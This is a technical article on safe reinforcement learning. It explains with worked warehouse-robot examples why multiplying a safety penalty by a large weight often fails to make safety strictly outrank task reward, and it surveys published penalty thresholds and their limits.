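# Why large reward multipliers fail to emulate strict priority between objectives

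## Strict priority and the weighted sum that stands in for it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers often have two objectives for an agent, one of which outranks the other. For example, a delivery robot should avoid hitting people and, as far as that allows, deliver quickly. A common way to express this ranking is to multiply the penalty for an accident by a large number, the multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward for deliveries, which gives the agent a single reward to maximize. A large enough multiplier sometimes ensures that safety takes priority. In other cases, no finite multiplier gives the intended ranking, or one exists in theory but the training software shrinks or distorts the penalty before the agent learns from it.

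### Basic terms and a running example

The usual model of the setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a robot might include where it stands, what it carries and who is nearby. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that sets the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1. The value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a given action in a state and follows the policy afterwards. Many algorithms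 learn Q-values from experience and then take the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns between 0 and 1 unit of task reward at each step, depending on how much useful carrying it does, and its discount factor is 0.99. Because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the task value of any policy lies between 0, for a robot that never does anything useful, and 100, for one that earns the full unit at every step forever. A collision has a safety cost of 1 and ends the episode, so no episode contains more than one. Ending the episode also cuts off future task reward, so a robot that could expect another 60 units loses 60 by colliding, even without a separate penalty.

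### Two ways to rank policies

Write R(π) for the expected task reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected safety cost. Under strict priority, π ranks above another policy π′ in two cases only:

- C(π) < C(π′), whatever the task rewards are;
- C(π) = C(π′) and R(π) > R(π′).

Mathematicians call strict priority a lexicographic order, because words in a dictionary are sorted the same way, by the second letter only when the first letters tie. The idea appeared early in reinforcement learning. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with problems that have several optimal solutions and need a further fixed criterion to choose among them. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the order as a series of filters. The first filter keeps the policies that do best on the top objective,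 and each later one keeps those of the remaining policies that do best on the next objective. If safety comes first, a policy filtered out on safety stays out, however high its task reward.

The weighted sum replaces the two quantities with one:

J(π) = R(π) − w · C(π)

In practice, the agent receives at every step the task reward minus w times that step's safety cost, where w is the multiplier. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expected totals combine in the same way if the rewards and costs have the same discount factor. The penalty for a collision then shrinks with delay at the same rate as a reward.

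Under the weighted sum, a riskier policy π beats a safer policy π′ exactly when

R(π) − R(π′) > w · (C(π) − C(π′))

So w is an exchange rate, with one expected violation offsetting w units of task reward. The agent will accept an extra probability p of a violation whenever doing so gains more than p · w in task reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for safe learning, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car makes more money by driving recklessly, even after the fines.

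Suppose the warehouse robot has three routes. Their task values already account for the reward lost when a collision ends the episode. For simplicity, a collision counts in full no matter when it happens.

| Route | Chance of a collision | Expected task reward | Weighted sum, w = 100 | Weighted sum, w = 1,000 | Weighted sum, w = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
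| Main aisle | 1% | 60 | 59 | 50 | 10 |
| Shortcut through the loading bay | 3% | 70 | 67 | 40 | −80 |

Strict priority ranks the long way round first. With a multiplier of 100, the weighted sum sends the robot through the loading bay, even though that multiplier equals the whole range of task value. At 1,000, it sends the robot down the main aisle. At 5,000, the weighted sum also ranks the long way round first.

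That agreement depends on which routes are available. Suppose a fourth route also earns 60 but has a collision chance of 1 in 100,000. At w = 5,000 its weighted sum is 59.95, well above the long way round's 40, but strict priority still rules it out. In general, a risky route that earns 20 units more than the safe one has the higher weighted sum whenever its collision chance is below 20/w. Raising w lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. A finite w can suffice if no available route has a collision chance between zero and the threshold.

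Strict priority violates the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility, while a weighted sum satisfies it. Under this axiom, for any good, middling and bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. With a weighted sum, such a gamble always exists (at a probability of 20/w in the warehouse). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses strict priority as an axiom called Safety First, under which a wonderful prospect with any chance of catastrophe ranks below a mediocre one with none. No gamble between the wonderful prospect and catastrophe can then match the mediocre prospect, because the ranking flips as soon as the chance of catastrophe is above zero. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which meet the other axioms but may violate continuity still maximize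 expected utility, with utility as a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the list has two entries in the Safety First case.

Their result concerns preferences over every possible gamble. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, as it is in the three-route table.

### Exchange rates in published reward functions

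Designers seldom state the exchange rate, but readers can calculate it from the coefficients. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the agent +10 for reaching its destination and −5 for a collision, along with smaller rewards for progress and speed. Suppose we count only the two large terms, a collision ends the trip, and p is the probability of a collision. Driving then has a higher expected reward than staying parked at zero if 10(1 − p) > 5p, which holds when the car crashes on fewer than two trips in three. The rewards for progress and speed favor driving even more.

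In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did a similar calculation on published driving rewards and found similar failures. They compared staying parked, arriving, and crashing halfway. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten publications they studied most closely, and in seven of those nine, crashing halfway earned more than staying parked. For the other two, they solved for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the paper's estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would have earned more than staying parked.

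The result is approximate, because the human crash rates are rough estimates, Knox and colleagues left out discounting, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game. The penalties were also modest, so the result provides little evidence about what a very large multiplier would do. It does provide some evidence about how designers choose weights. Eight of the research groups described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained agent looked satisfactory. A weight chosen this way depends on the agent and test track used at the time, and the designers may never have considered how many deliveries a collision is worth.

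### What "safety first" can mean

The phrase covers at least three demands, and they can pick different policies.

Strict priority, as defined above, requires **the least possible expected number of violations**. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related criterion, calling a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. In the warehouse, the two criteria are the same apart from discounting, because an episode can contain at most one collision.

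A no-violations requirement means the agent must stay safe with probability 1. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) argues that many safety-critical applications need this of the final policy because any inadmissible action could be catastrophic. If a collision-free policy exists, the requirement allows the same policies as the safety part of strict priority, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. If forklifts sometimes run into the robot whatever it does, no policy meets the requirement, but strict priority still ranks the available policies.

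In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a budget for violations and the agent maximizes task reward within it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed this approach as the main formalism for safe exploration. With a budget of 2%, the warehouse robot takes the main aisle instead of the safer, longer route, because risk below the budget doesn't reduce its reward.

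A limit can apply to the expected number of violations or to the chance of any violation, and the two differ when an episode can contain several. The chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number, so a limit on the expected number also limits the chance. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact. For an episode of T + 1 steps and a tolerated chance δ, it assigns 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the chance of any. Discounting loosens the guarantee by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). A limit on the chance does not imply the same limit on the expected number. For example, a policy that violates the constraint in one episode out of a thousand, but for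 fifty steps in that episode, has a 0.1% chance of violation and an expected 0.05 violations per episode. It meets a 1% limit on the chance but exceeds a limit of 0.01 on the expected number.

A budget of zero can give the same result as strict priority, as it does in a path-planning example by Shakerinava and colleagues, but it is harder to achieve in training. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* tested three standard constrained algorithms on a stabilization task with a budget close to zero, and the agents either failed to improve or ended with a cost above zero.

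From here on, "safety first" means minimizing the expected number of violations and using task reward only to break ties. The designer doesn't have to set a threshold, which Skalse and colleagues count as an advantage because nobody has to know beforehand how much safety the environment permits. But if every useful trip carries some risk and parking carries none, the optimal policy is to stay parked. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priority suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. A designer who won't accept a parked robot is willing to trade some safety for task reward, and would do better to state the exchange rate.

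### Why designers use a multiplier, and how it goes wrong

A weighted sum is practical because it provides the single number per step that standard algorithms require. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, call weighting the most common way to specify preferences in advance. They say its main benefit is that rewards still add up over time, so off-the-shelf methods work unchanged. Ranking objectives directly takes one of the existing specialized algorithms, and Tercan and Prabhu think the need for one has kept a related method, which ranks objectives up to set thresholds, from becoming common. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also object in principle to a separate safety cost, because it is one more signal to design and may be as hard to get right as the reward. They argue that designers should look for a better reward instead.

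Tercan and Prabhu object that weights take considerable domain knowledge to set, and that objectives often come in units with no natural rate of conversion, such as money, time and carbon emissions. Ray and colleagues add that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right weight in a way that a designer could check before training. A designer who guesses may set the weight too high or too low.

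A weighted sum can depart from strict priority in two ways. In the first, the agent trades safety for reward. The robot goes through the loading bay because the exchange rate makes the risk worth taking, even though it could have learned a policy with a lower expected safety cost. In the second, the agent is safe but no longer learns the task. The robot stays parked, although the long way round is free of risk and earns a reward of 40. Strict priority ranks a parked robot below an equally safe one that delivers.

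Several papers give evidence of the second kind of failure. Ray and colleagues report that an agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too severe. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small grid world from 0 to −5 and found that large penalties lengthened training. Knox and colleagues describe how a car that drives badly early in training can get stuck. Under a heavy collision penalty, it correctly learns that driving at its current skill level is worse than standing still, so it stops moving and never gets the experience it needs to improve. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves.

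Raising w increases the penalty for each collision, which discourages the robot from trading collisions for task reward. But it also increases the losses early in training, when the robot is still clumsy, and so makes it more likely to learn to stand still. Collision counts alone will not reveal this second failure, because a robot that stands still has no collisions. Detecting it requires comparing the robot's task reward with what an equally safe policy could have earned.

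## How large the multiplier must be: horizon, discount and value ranges

In the three-route warehouse, a multiplier of 1,000 was too small and one of 5,000 was large enough. In the table, the main aisle earns 20 units more than the long way round and adds a collision chance of 0.01, so the two routes have equal weighted sums at w = 20/0.01 = 2,000. The same calculation for the loading bay gives 30/0.03 = 1,000. The multiplier must therefore exceed 2,000, the larger of the two values.

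### The range-over-gap rule

A designer rarely knows the reward and the collision chance of every policy, but may know some limits on them. Let π* be an optimal policy under strict priority, and let π be any policy with a higher expected safety cost. The safer policy π* has the higher weighted sum if

w · (C(π) − C(π*)) > R(π) − R(π*)

The right-hand side is never more than the task-value range. The left-hand side is never less than w times the safety gap, the smallest difference in expected safety cost between a policy that is best on safety and one that is not. So the inequality holds for every riskier policy if

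w > task-value range / safety gap

Policies that tie with π* on safety incur the same penalty as π*, so the weighted sum ranks them by task reward, as strict priority does.

The rule gives a multiplier that is sufficient but can be much larger than needed. In the warehouse, the task-value range is 100 and the safety gap is 0.01, so the rule gives 10,000, five times the needed 2,000. The two differ because no route combines the largest gain in reward with the smallest added risk. Adding the fourth route, with its collision chance of 1 in 100,000, raises the needed multiplier to 20/0.00001, or 2 million, and the rule's multiplier to 10 million. A multiplier just above the task-value range is guaranteed to be enough only if the safety gap is at least 1, as when the robot chooses between a certain collision and none.

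### Why a finite process has a finite needed multiplier

Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1. A deterministic policy takes one fixed action in each state, so 10 states and 4 actions allow 4^10 deterministic policies, about a million. Let C* be the lowest safety cost among them, and R* the highest task reward among the policies with that cost. For each policy π whose cost is above C*, compute the multiplier at which it draws level with the best safe policy:

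(R(π) − R*) / (C(π) − C*)

The list of policies is finite and no denominator is zero, so these ratios have a maximum. Let w₀ be that maximum, or zero if no ratio is positive. For any w above w₀, every deterministic policy that is not optimal under strict priority has a weighted sum below R* − w · C*.

The agent may also choose actions at random. In a finite discounted process, a randomizing policy's expected reward and cost are averages of those of deterministic policies, with the same weights for both. Its weighted sum is therefore the same average of their weighted sums, and equals the maximum only if all the weight falls on the best deterministic policies. Such a mixture has safety cost C* and task reward R*, so it is also optimal under strict priority. This completes the proof that a finite needed multiplier exists.

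Randomizing can make the difference in safety between policies arbitrarily small. A robot that takes the main aisle on one trip in a thousand, and the long way round on the rest, has a collision chance of 0.00001. But it also gains only 0.02 units of reward, so the ratio of reward gained to collision chance is still 2,000. The safety gap in the range-over-gap rule should therefore come from the deterministic policies alone.

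The proof is little help in finding w₀, because 100 states and 4 actions already give about 10^60 deterministic policies. It also requires the list to be finite, since an infinite list of ratios may have no largest member. This can happen when the robot can choose its speed or distance on a continuous scale.

### Linear programs and longer rankings

Operations researchers asked the same question about linear programs, which are problems of choosing quantities to minimize a linear function under linear constraints. A finite decision process is a special case in which the quantities are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. Sherali studied how to characterize and compute suitable weights in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982). Sherali and Soyster studied the relationship between ranked and weighted problems in *Preemptive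 and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), where "preemptive" means strictly ranked.

Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, describe the central result as well known. With k ranked objectives, give the j-th one the weight N^(k − j). If N is large enough, the weighted program has exactly the same optimal solutions as the ranked one. Their addition is a value of N that works whatever the right-hand sides of the constraints are, so it remains valid when a capacity or a demand changes. Earlier weights depended on those numbers. If all the coefficients are whole numbers, it is enough that

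N ≥ 3 · Δ · c

Here Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of the constraint matrix, and c is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective. For example, N = 150 is enough when Δ = 1 and c = 50.

Like the warehouse calculation, the proof compares a range with a gap. Any solution that is not optimal has an improving direction whose entries are whole numbers no larger than Δ. Among the objectives that change after a step in that direction, the highest-ranked one improves by at least 1, because it changes only by whole numbers. Each lower objective worsens by at most N/3. Since the weights fall by a factor of N from one rank to the next, the weighted losses add up to at most half the weighted gain.

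The ratios multiply as the ranking gets longer, as the powers of N show. Suppose the warehouse ranks collisions first, damaged parcels second and deliveries third. Deliveries have a range of 100 units, the expected number of damaged parcels runs from 0 to 10, and the smallest difference between policies is 0.01 for both collisions and damage. By the range-over-gap rule, the weight on damage must exceed 100/0.01 = 10,000. At that weight, damage and deliveries together span 100 + 10 × 10,000 = 100,100 units, so the weight on collisions must exceed 100,100/0.01, or about 10 million. With only collisions and deliveries, any weight above 10,000 would be enough. A fourth objective ranked above collisions, also with a gap of 0.01, would need a weight of about 1 billion.

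Airlines face much longer rankings of objectives when they let pilots bid for schedules in order of seniority. Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier (2022), in *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system*, note that suitable weights exist but must generally grow exponentially with the number of pilots. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9, powers of 10 are large enough, and the most senior of 100 pilots gets a weight of 10^99. Tellache and colleagues report that earlier researchers rejected weights for realistic numbers of pilots because computers lack the numerical precision to handle them. Their method compares the ranked scores directly and solved most realistic instances with up to 100 pilots in about an hour.

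A particular problem can need a much smaller multiplier than the general formula suggests. In *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018), weights that only doubled from one rank to the next gave the correct ranked solution on the test instances that the solver finished within its time limit. However, this is hard to know beforehand. According to *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* (2018), finding correct weights can take a long time.

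Yager's *Prioritized OWA aggregation* instead scores each option between 0 and 1 on every criterion and adds up the scores with weights that depend on the scores. An option that does badly on a high-priority criterion gets less weight on the lower-priority ones. Because the weights differ from option to option, the total is not a linear function of the scores.

A simple rule of this kind adds the safety score to the product of the safety and delivery scores. If safety is the chance of avoiding a collision and delivery is the task value divided by 100, the main aisle scores 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 1.584 and the long way round scores 1 + 1 × 0.40 = 1.4, so the rule picks the riskier route. It reduces the credit for deliveries in proportion to the loss of safety, which gives safety a mild priority that is far from strict. The rule is also awkward for reinforcement learning, because the credit for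 a delivery depends on the safety of the whole policy, which the agent cannot calculate when it receives the reward for a single step.

### Delay between the decision and the collision

The three-route example left the penalty undiscounted. With discounting, a long delay can raise the needed multiplier enormously.

Suppose the robot can take a job that earns 1 unit per step but wears out its brakes, so that it is certain to collide after H steps. From the moment it accepts the job, nothing can prevent the collision. The alternative is a safe policy that earns 0. The job's task reward, discounted to the start, is 1 + γ + … + γ^(H − 1) = (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), and the penalty is worth w · γ^H. The robot declines the job only if the penalty outweighs the reward:

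w > (1 − γ^H) / ((1 − γ) · γ^H) = (γ^(−H) − 1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 100 · (γ^(−H) − 1).

| Discount factor | Steps until the collision (H) | Discounted task reward | Share of the penalty left after discounting | Needed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.6 | 90% | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63.4 | 37% | 173 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 99.3 | 0.66% | 15,120 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 99.996 | 0.0043% | 2.3 million |
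| 0.999 | 1,000 | 632 | 37% | 1,720 |

At γ = 0.99, the task reward hardly changes between 500 and 1,000 steps, but the needed multiplier grows about 150-fold, almost entirely because the discounted penalty shrinks. In the range-over-gap rule, the task-value range barely grows while the safety gap, measured in discounted collisions, keeps falling. For long delays, the needed multiplier doubles about every 69 steps. The multiplier of 5,000 from the warehouse table would deter the robot only from collisions up to 391 steps away.

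As the last row suggests, a discount factor closer to 1 always makes the problem easier for this job. In general, though, raising the discount factor has two opposed effects. It preserves more of a delayed penalty, which lowers the needed multiplier, but it also gives more weight to distant rewards and costs, which can widen the task-value range and raise the needed multiplier.

The second effect appears if the safe policy loses reward at every step. Suppose it loses 1 unit per step forever, perhaps because the robot must keep circling an obstacle. A collision would end the episode and these losses, which gives the robot a second incentive to take the dangerous job. The multiplier needed becomes (2γ^(−H) − 1)/(1 − γ). For H = 10, it is 4,094 at γ = 0.5, falls to 47 at γ = 0.9, and rises again to 121 at γ = 0.99 and 1,020 at γ = 0.999.

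### A penalty formula for irrecoverable states

The brake example assumes that the designer knows the one dangerous job and its payoff. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty that works without this knowledge. The penalty is calculated from the highest and lowest possible reward per step and a limit on how long a disaster can take to unfold.

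If a car is heading for a pedestrian, too close and too fast to stop, it has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable. They assume that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H* steps, whatever the agent does, and that an action in a given state always has the same result. For the car, H* is about the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

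In their setup, a violation puts the agent in a state that it can never leave, where it receives −C at every step. Rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max. Their Lemma 3.1 states that every safe action has a higher optimal Q-value than every unsafe action if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^(H*) − r_max

The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H* steps and must then pay C forever, for a total of

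(r_max · (1 − γ^(H*)) − C · γ^(H*)) / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever and earn a total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the total after an unsafe action to be smaller than this, and solving for C, gives the condition. If C satisfies it, an optimal policy never takes an unsafe action when a safe one is available. The designer only has to identify the violations, such as contact with a pedestrian, and not the irrecoverable states that precede them.

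C is easy to misread because it is a penalty applied at every step after the failure. A one-time penalty of C/(1 − γ) has the same effect, and Thomas and colleagues implement it this way. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the lemma requires C to exceed about 0.106. The equivalent one-time penalty is 10.6, the same as in the first row of the table. Applying 0.106 only once, at the moment of the crash, would make the penalty 100 times too small.

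Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm around this formula and tested it on four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large actions. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The researchers removed the bonus that the standard hopper, ant and humanoid tasks give for every step the robot stays upright, because it already rewards safety.

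The algorithm trained several neural networks to predict the robot's next state and used them to simulate 10 steps ahead from states the robot had already visited. The discount factor was 0.99. After each episode, the algorithm recalculated C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. Thomas and colleagues ran it with five random seeds per task and compared it with four earlier safe-learning methods without such a model. Their algorithm earned similar or higher returns with a fraction of the violations. They also ran the algorithm it was based on, which is equivalent to setting C to zero. That version learned about as quickly but had more violations, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the penalty and not from prediction alone.

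The researchers also fixed C by hand at several values. Larger values substantially reduced violations, but the robots learned to collect task reward more slowly. Lemma 3.1 doesn't predict this slowdown because it concerns a policy that is already optimal. The trained robots also had violations, which an optimal policy would have avoided. The paper's guarantee for learned models requires the agent to assume the worst outcome possible under its model. In the experiments, the researchers instead averaged the models' predictions because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

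### A threshold above which every penalty works

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result of the same kind. They divide the states into those from which the agent can avoid failure forever, called the viability kernel, and those from which it cannot. Reaching a failure state incurs a one-time penalty p, which plays the role of w when an episode can contain only one failure. They ask when every optimal policy for the penalized problem is also safe and earns as much task reward as any safe policy can.

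Theorem 2 answers that a finite threshold p* exists, and that every penalty above it works, provided there is an upper limit T on the time between leaving the viability kernel and failing. In continuous time, the threshold is

p* = (r · τ − V) · e^(T/τ) − r · τ

Here r is the highest reward per unit of time outside the viability kernel, V is the lowest value of any state inside it under the best safe policy, and τ is the agent's time horizon. The discount factor is γ = e^(−1/τ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 99.5 steps.

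Once failure is inevitable, the agent can collect r for at most a time T before incurring the penalty p, so its value is at most r · τ · (1 − e^(−T/τ)) − p · e^(−T/τ). This bound decreases without limit as p grows. When it drops below V, every doomed state has a lower value than every safe one, so an optimal agent never leaves the viability kernel. Setting the bound equal to V and solving for p gives the formula. With r = 1 and V = 0, it becomes τ · (e^(T/τ) − 1), the continuous-time counterpart of the brake calculation.

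Larger penalties do not worsen the exact optimum, because an agent that starts in the viability kernel and stays there never incurs the penalty. Its task reward and the choice among safe policies are the same at p = 2p* as at p = 1,000p*.

The threshold grows exponentially with T/τ, the time to failure divided by the agent's horizon. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches a goal at the far end, and gains 1 unit per second while falling off the near end. The general formula gives only an upper bound on the smallest sufficient penalty, but the bound is exact in this example. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a horizon of 1 second, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall takes 1 second and 295 if it takes 5 seconds.

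They conclude that when one unsafe state leads to another, the designer should penalize the earlier one. If the shelf robot's episode ends with a penalty as soon as the robot crosses the edge, the threshold falls to about 1 in both cases. For the job that wears out the brakes over 1,000 steps, a penalty of 100 applied when the job is accepted would have the same effect as one of 2.3 million applied at the collision. But the designer must then know which decisions make a collision unavoidable, which Thomas and colleagues' formula does not require.

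The theorem applies to exact solutions in a system without chance events. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can hamper exploration or make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, so that small input errors cause large errors in the result. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Their proof does not apply to policies represented by neural networks, because changing the learned value of an unsafe state can also change the values of safe ones. They call it an open question whether a finite penalty ensures safety in that case.

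A designer usually can't compute p* either. The formula requires the longest time to failure and the lowest value of any viable state, and finding either takes detailed knowledge of how the system behaves. Many standard continuous-time models have no longest time to failure. In such a model, the closer a robot starts to perfect balance, the longer it takes to fall over, without limit, although a real robot would soon tip. Massiani and colleagues suggest adjusting the model so that failure comes within a fixed time.

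### What changes the answer after w has been set

The needed multiplier belongs to a particular task, reward and discount factor, and designers often change these after choosing w.

Longer episodes can require a larger multiplier because they can include later collisions. Suppose the warehouse robot trains in episodes of 200 steps with γ = 0.99. The brake job then needs a multiplier of at most 646, because no collision can occur after the episode ends. Setting w to 1,000 leaves a comfortable margin. If a bigger battery later allows episodes of 500 steps, the needed multiplier can rise to 15,120, and a w of 1,000 is then too small to rule out a job that ends in a collision at step 500.

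The effect of a new reward bonus depends on where the agent can earn it. If the brake job gives 3 units of reward per step instead of 1, the needed multiplier triples. A bonus for every step without a collision lowers the needed multiplier, because the safe policy collects it forever and the dangerous one only until the crash. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step lowers the multiplier by 10, from 10.6 to 0.6 for a collision after 10 steps. This is why removing the upright bonus made Thomas and colleagues' test of the penalty more informative.

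Massiani and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 unit for being at rest at the target orbit, any failure penalty above zero was enough. They then tried a reward of 1 for being near the target altitude at any speed, a plausible way to make learning easier. The required penalty rose to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could now collect reward on its way to failure. With a different reward, which subtracted units for high speed and thruster use, the required penalty was 136, because the satellite now lost reward in some safe states. In all these examples, the reward per step stayed between -2 and 2.

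Changing the discount factor can affect the required multiplier more than any other change, and designers may do it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as faster or more stable learning. For a collision 1,000 steps away, a multiplier of 2,000 is enough at γ = 0.999 but more than a thousand times too small at γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor can also make a multiplier too small. For the robot that loses 1 unit per step by staying safe, with a collision 10 steps away, a multiplier of 200 is enough at γ = 0.99 but about five times too small at γ = 0.999.

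## How chance and fine-grained choices raise the needed multiplier

The job that wears out the robot's brakes makes a collision certain, but most dangerous choices only make one more likely. Without discounting, a policy's expected safety cost is its probability of a collision, because an episode contains at most one. The safety gap is then a difference between two probabilities, which can be very small.

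### Small differences in probability

Suppose the robot can reach the packing station by two corridors. The north corridor has a collision chance of 0.0002 and a task value of 50. The south corridor has a collision chance of 0.0003 and a task value of 55. Strict priority picks the north corridor. The weighted sum does so only if

w > 5 / 0.0001 = 50,000

At w = 40,000, the north corridor scores 50 − 8 = 42 and the south corridor scores 55 − 12 = 43, so the robot goes south. The penalty is 400 times the most task reward the robot could earn, yet the robot still chooses the route with one more expected collision per 10,000 trips.

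Only the difference between the two chances matters. If the chances were 0.5000 and 0.5001, the robot would crash on about half its trips either way, and the needed multiplier would still be 50,000. A background risk therefore does not change the needed multiplier if it adds the same amount to every policy's chance of a crash.

Differences this small are common because an accident often requires several unlikely events. Suppose a worker steps into the south corridor on one trip in 100, and the robot's sensor misses a worker one time in 100. Together, these events add one collision per 10,000 trips. If the robot could predict that both would happen on a given trip, it would be choosing between a certain collision and none, and any multiplier above 5 would be enough. It can't predict either event before choosing, so its calculation divides the penalty by 10,000.

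Chance that comes before the decision has no such effect. Suppose that in one episode out of 10,000 the robot finds a worker blocking a doorway, where pushing through gains 5 units and causes a certain collision. Averaged over all episodes, a policy of pushing through gains 0.0005 units and adds 0.0001 collisions, a ratio of 5. The rarity of the situation cancels out, because it shrinks the reward and the risk by the same factor. The range-over-gap rule misses this cancellation and gives a multiplier of a million. (A learning agent has a separate difficulty with such doorways, since it seldom sees the penalty.)

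### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues study environments in which every episode ends in a goal state, and some of these states are unsafe. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for entering an unsafe state that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards. A safe policy is again one with the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe state.

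The 2023 version of the paper calculates this penalty from two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that is sure to finish. The controllability, C, is the smallest nonzero difference that a choice of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. With task rewards per step between R_min and R_max, the penalty is

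(R_max − R_min) · D / C

This is the range-over-gap rule written in terms of the environment, with C as the safety gap. If R_min ≤ 0 ≤ R_max, every policy's total task reward lies between R_min · D and R_max · D, so the numerator covers the whole range of task values.

For example, a robot at the start of a slippery ramp receives a reward of −1 for each ordinary step. If it rushes, it slides into an unsafe state on the next step. If it moves carefully, each step has a 10% chance of reaching the safe goal, a 10% chance of sliding into the unsafe state and an 80% chance of leaving it in place. On the step into the unsafe state, a penalty P replaces the usual reward. Rushing is therefore worth −P. Moving carefully takes 5 steps on average and ends in the unsafe state half the time, so it is worth −4.5 − 0.5P. The robot moves carefully only if P is above 9. With rewards between −1 and 0, D =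 5 and C = 0.5, the formula gives 10.

Now suppose the ramp is more slippery, and each careful step has a 2% chance of reaching the goal and an 18% chance of sliding into the unsafe state. The episode still takes 5 steps on average, but care now improves the chance of a safe ending by only 0.1. The robot needs a penalty above 41, and the formula gives 50. Because care now reduces the risk less, the penalty must be larger to make care worth the delay.

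Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a toy problem called the chain-walk for the same purpose. They computed the optimal policy for a range of penalties, recorded how often each policy failed, and found that penalties that are too small can produce unsafe policies.

### Is a smaller penalty always unsafe?

Theorem 1 of the 2023 version states that the optimal policy is safe for every task reward if the penalty is larger than the formula's value (part i), and unsafe for every task reward if the penalty is smaller (part ii).

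Part (ii) is false as stated. Suppose a robot stands before two doors, one leading to a safe goal and the other to an unsafe one. Task rewards range from 0 to 1, the episode lasts one step, and the choice of door determines the outcome, so D and C are both 1 and the formula gives a penalty of 1. But if the task gives a reward of 1 for the safe door, the robot needs no penalty to choose it, because the task reward already favors safety.

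The slippery ramp is a second counterexample, in which the task reward does not favor safety. At a penalty of 9.5, below the formula's 10, moving carefully is worth −9.25 and rushing −9.5, so the optimal policy is still safe. The formula multiplies the longest episode by the widest range of rewards and divides by the smallest difference in risk. In most environments, no single decision combines all three extremes. A penalty below such a bound may therefore fail for some tasks, but it need not fail for any.

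In a weaker 2024 restatement, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give lower and upper bounds for the Minmax penalty instead of an exact value. They also say that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every environment.

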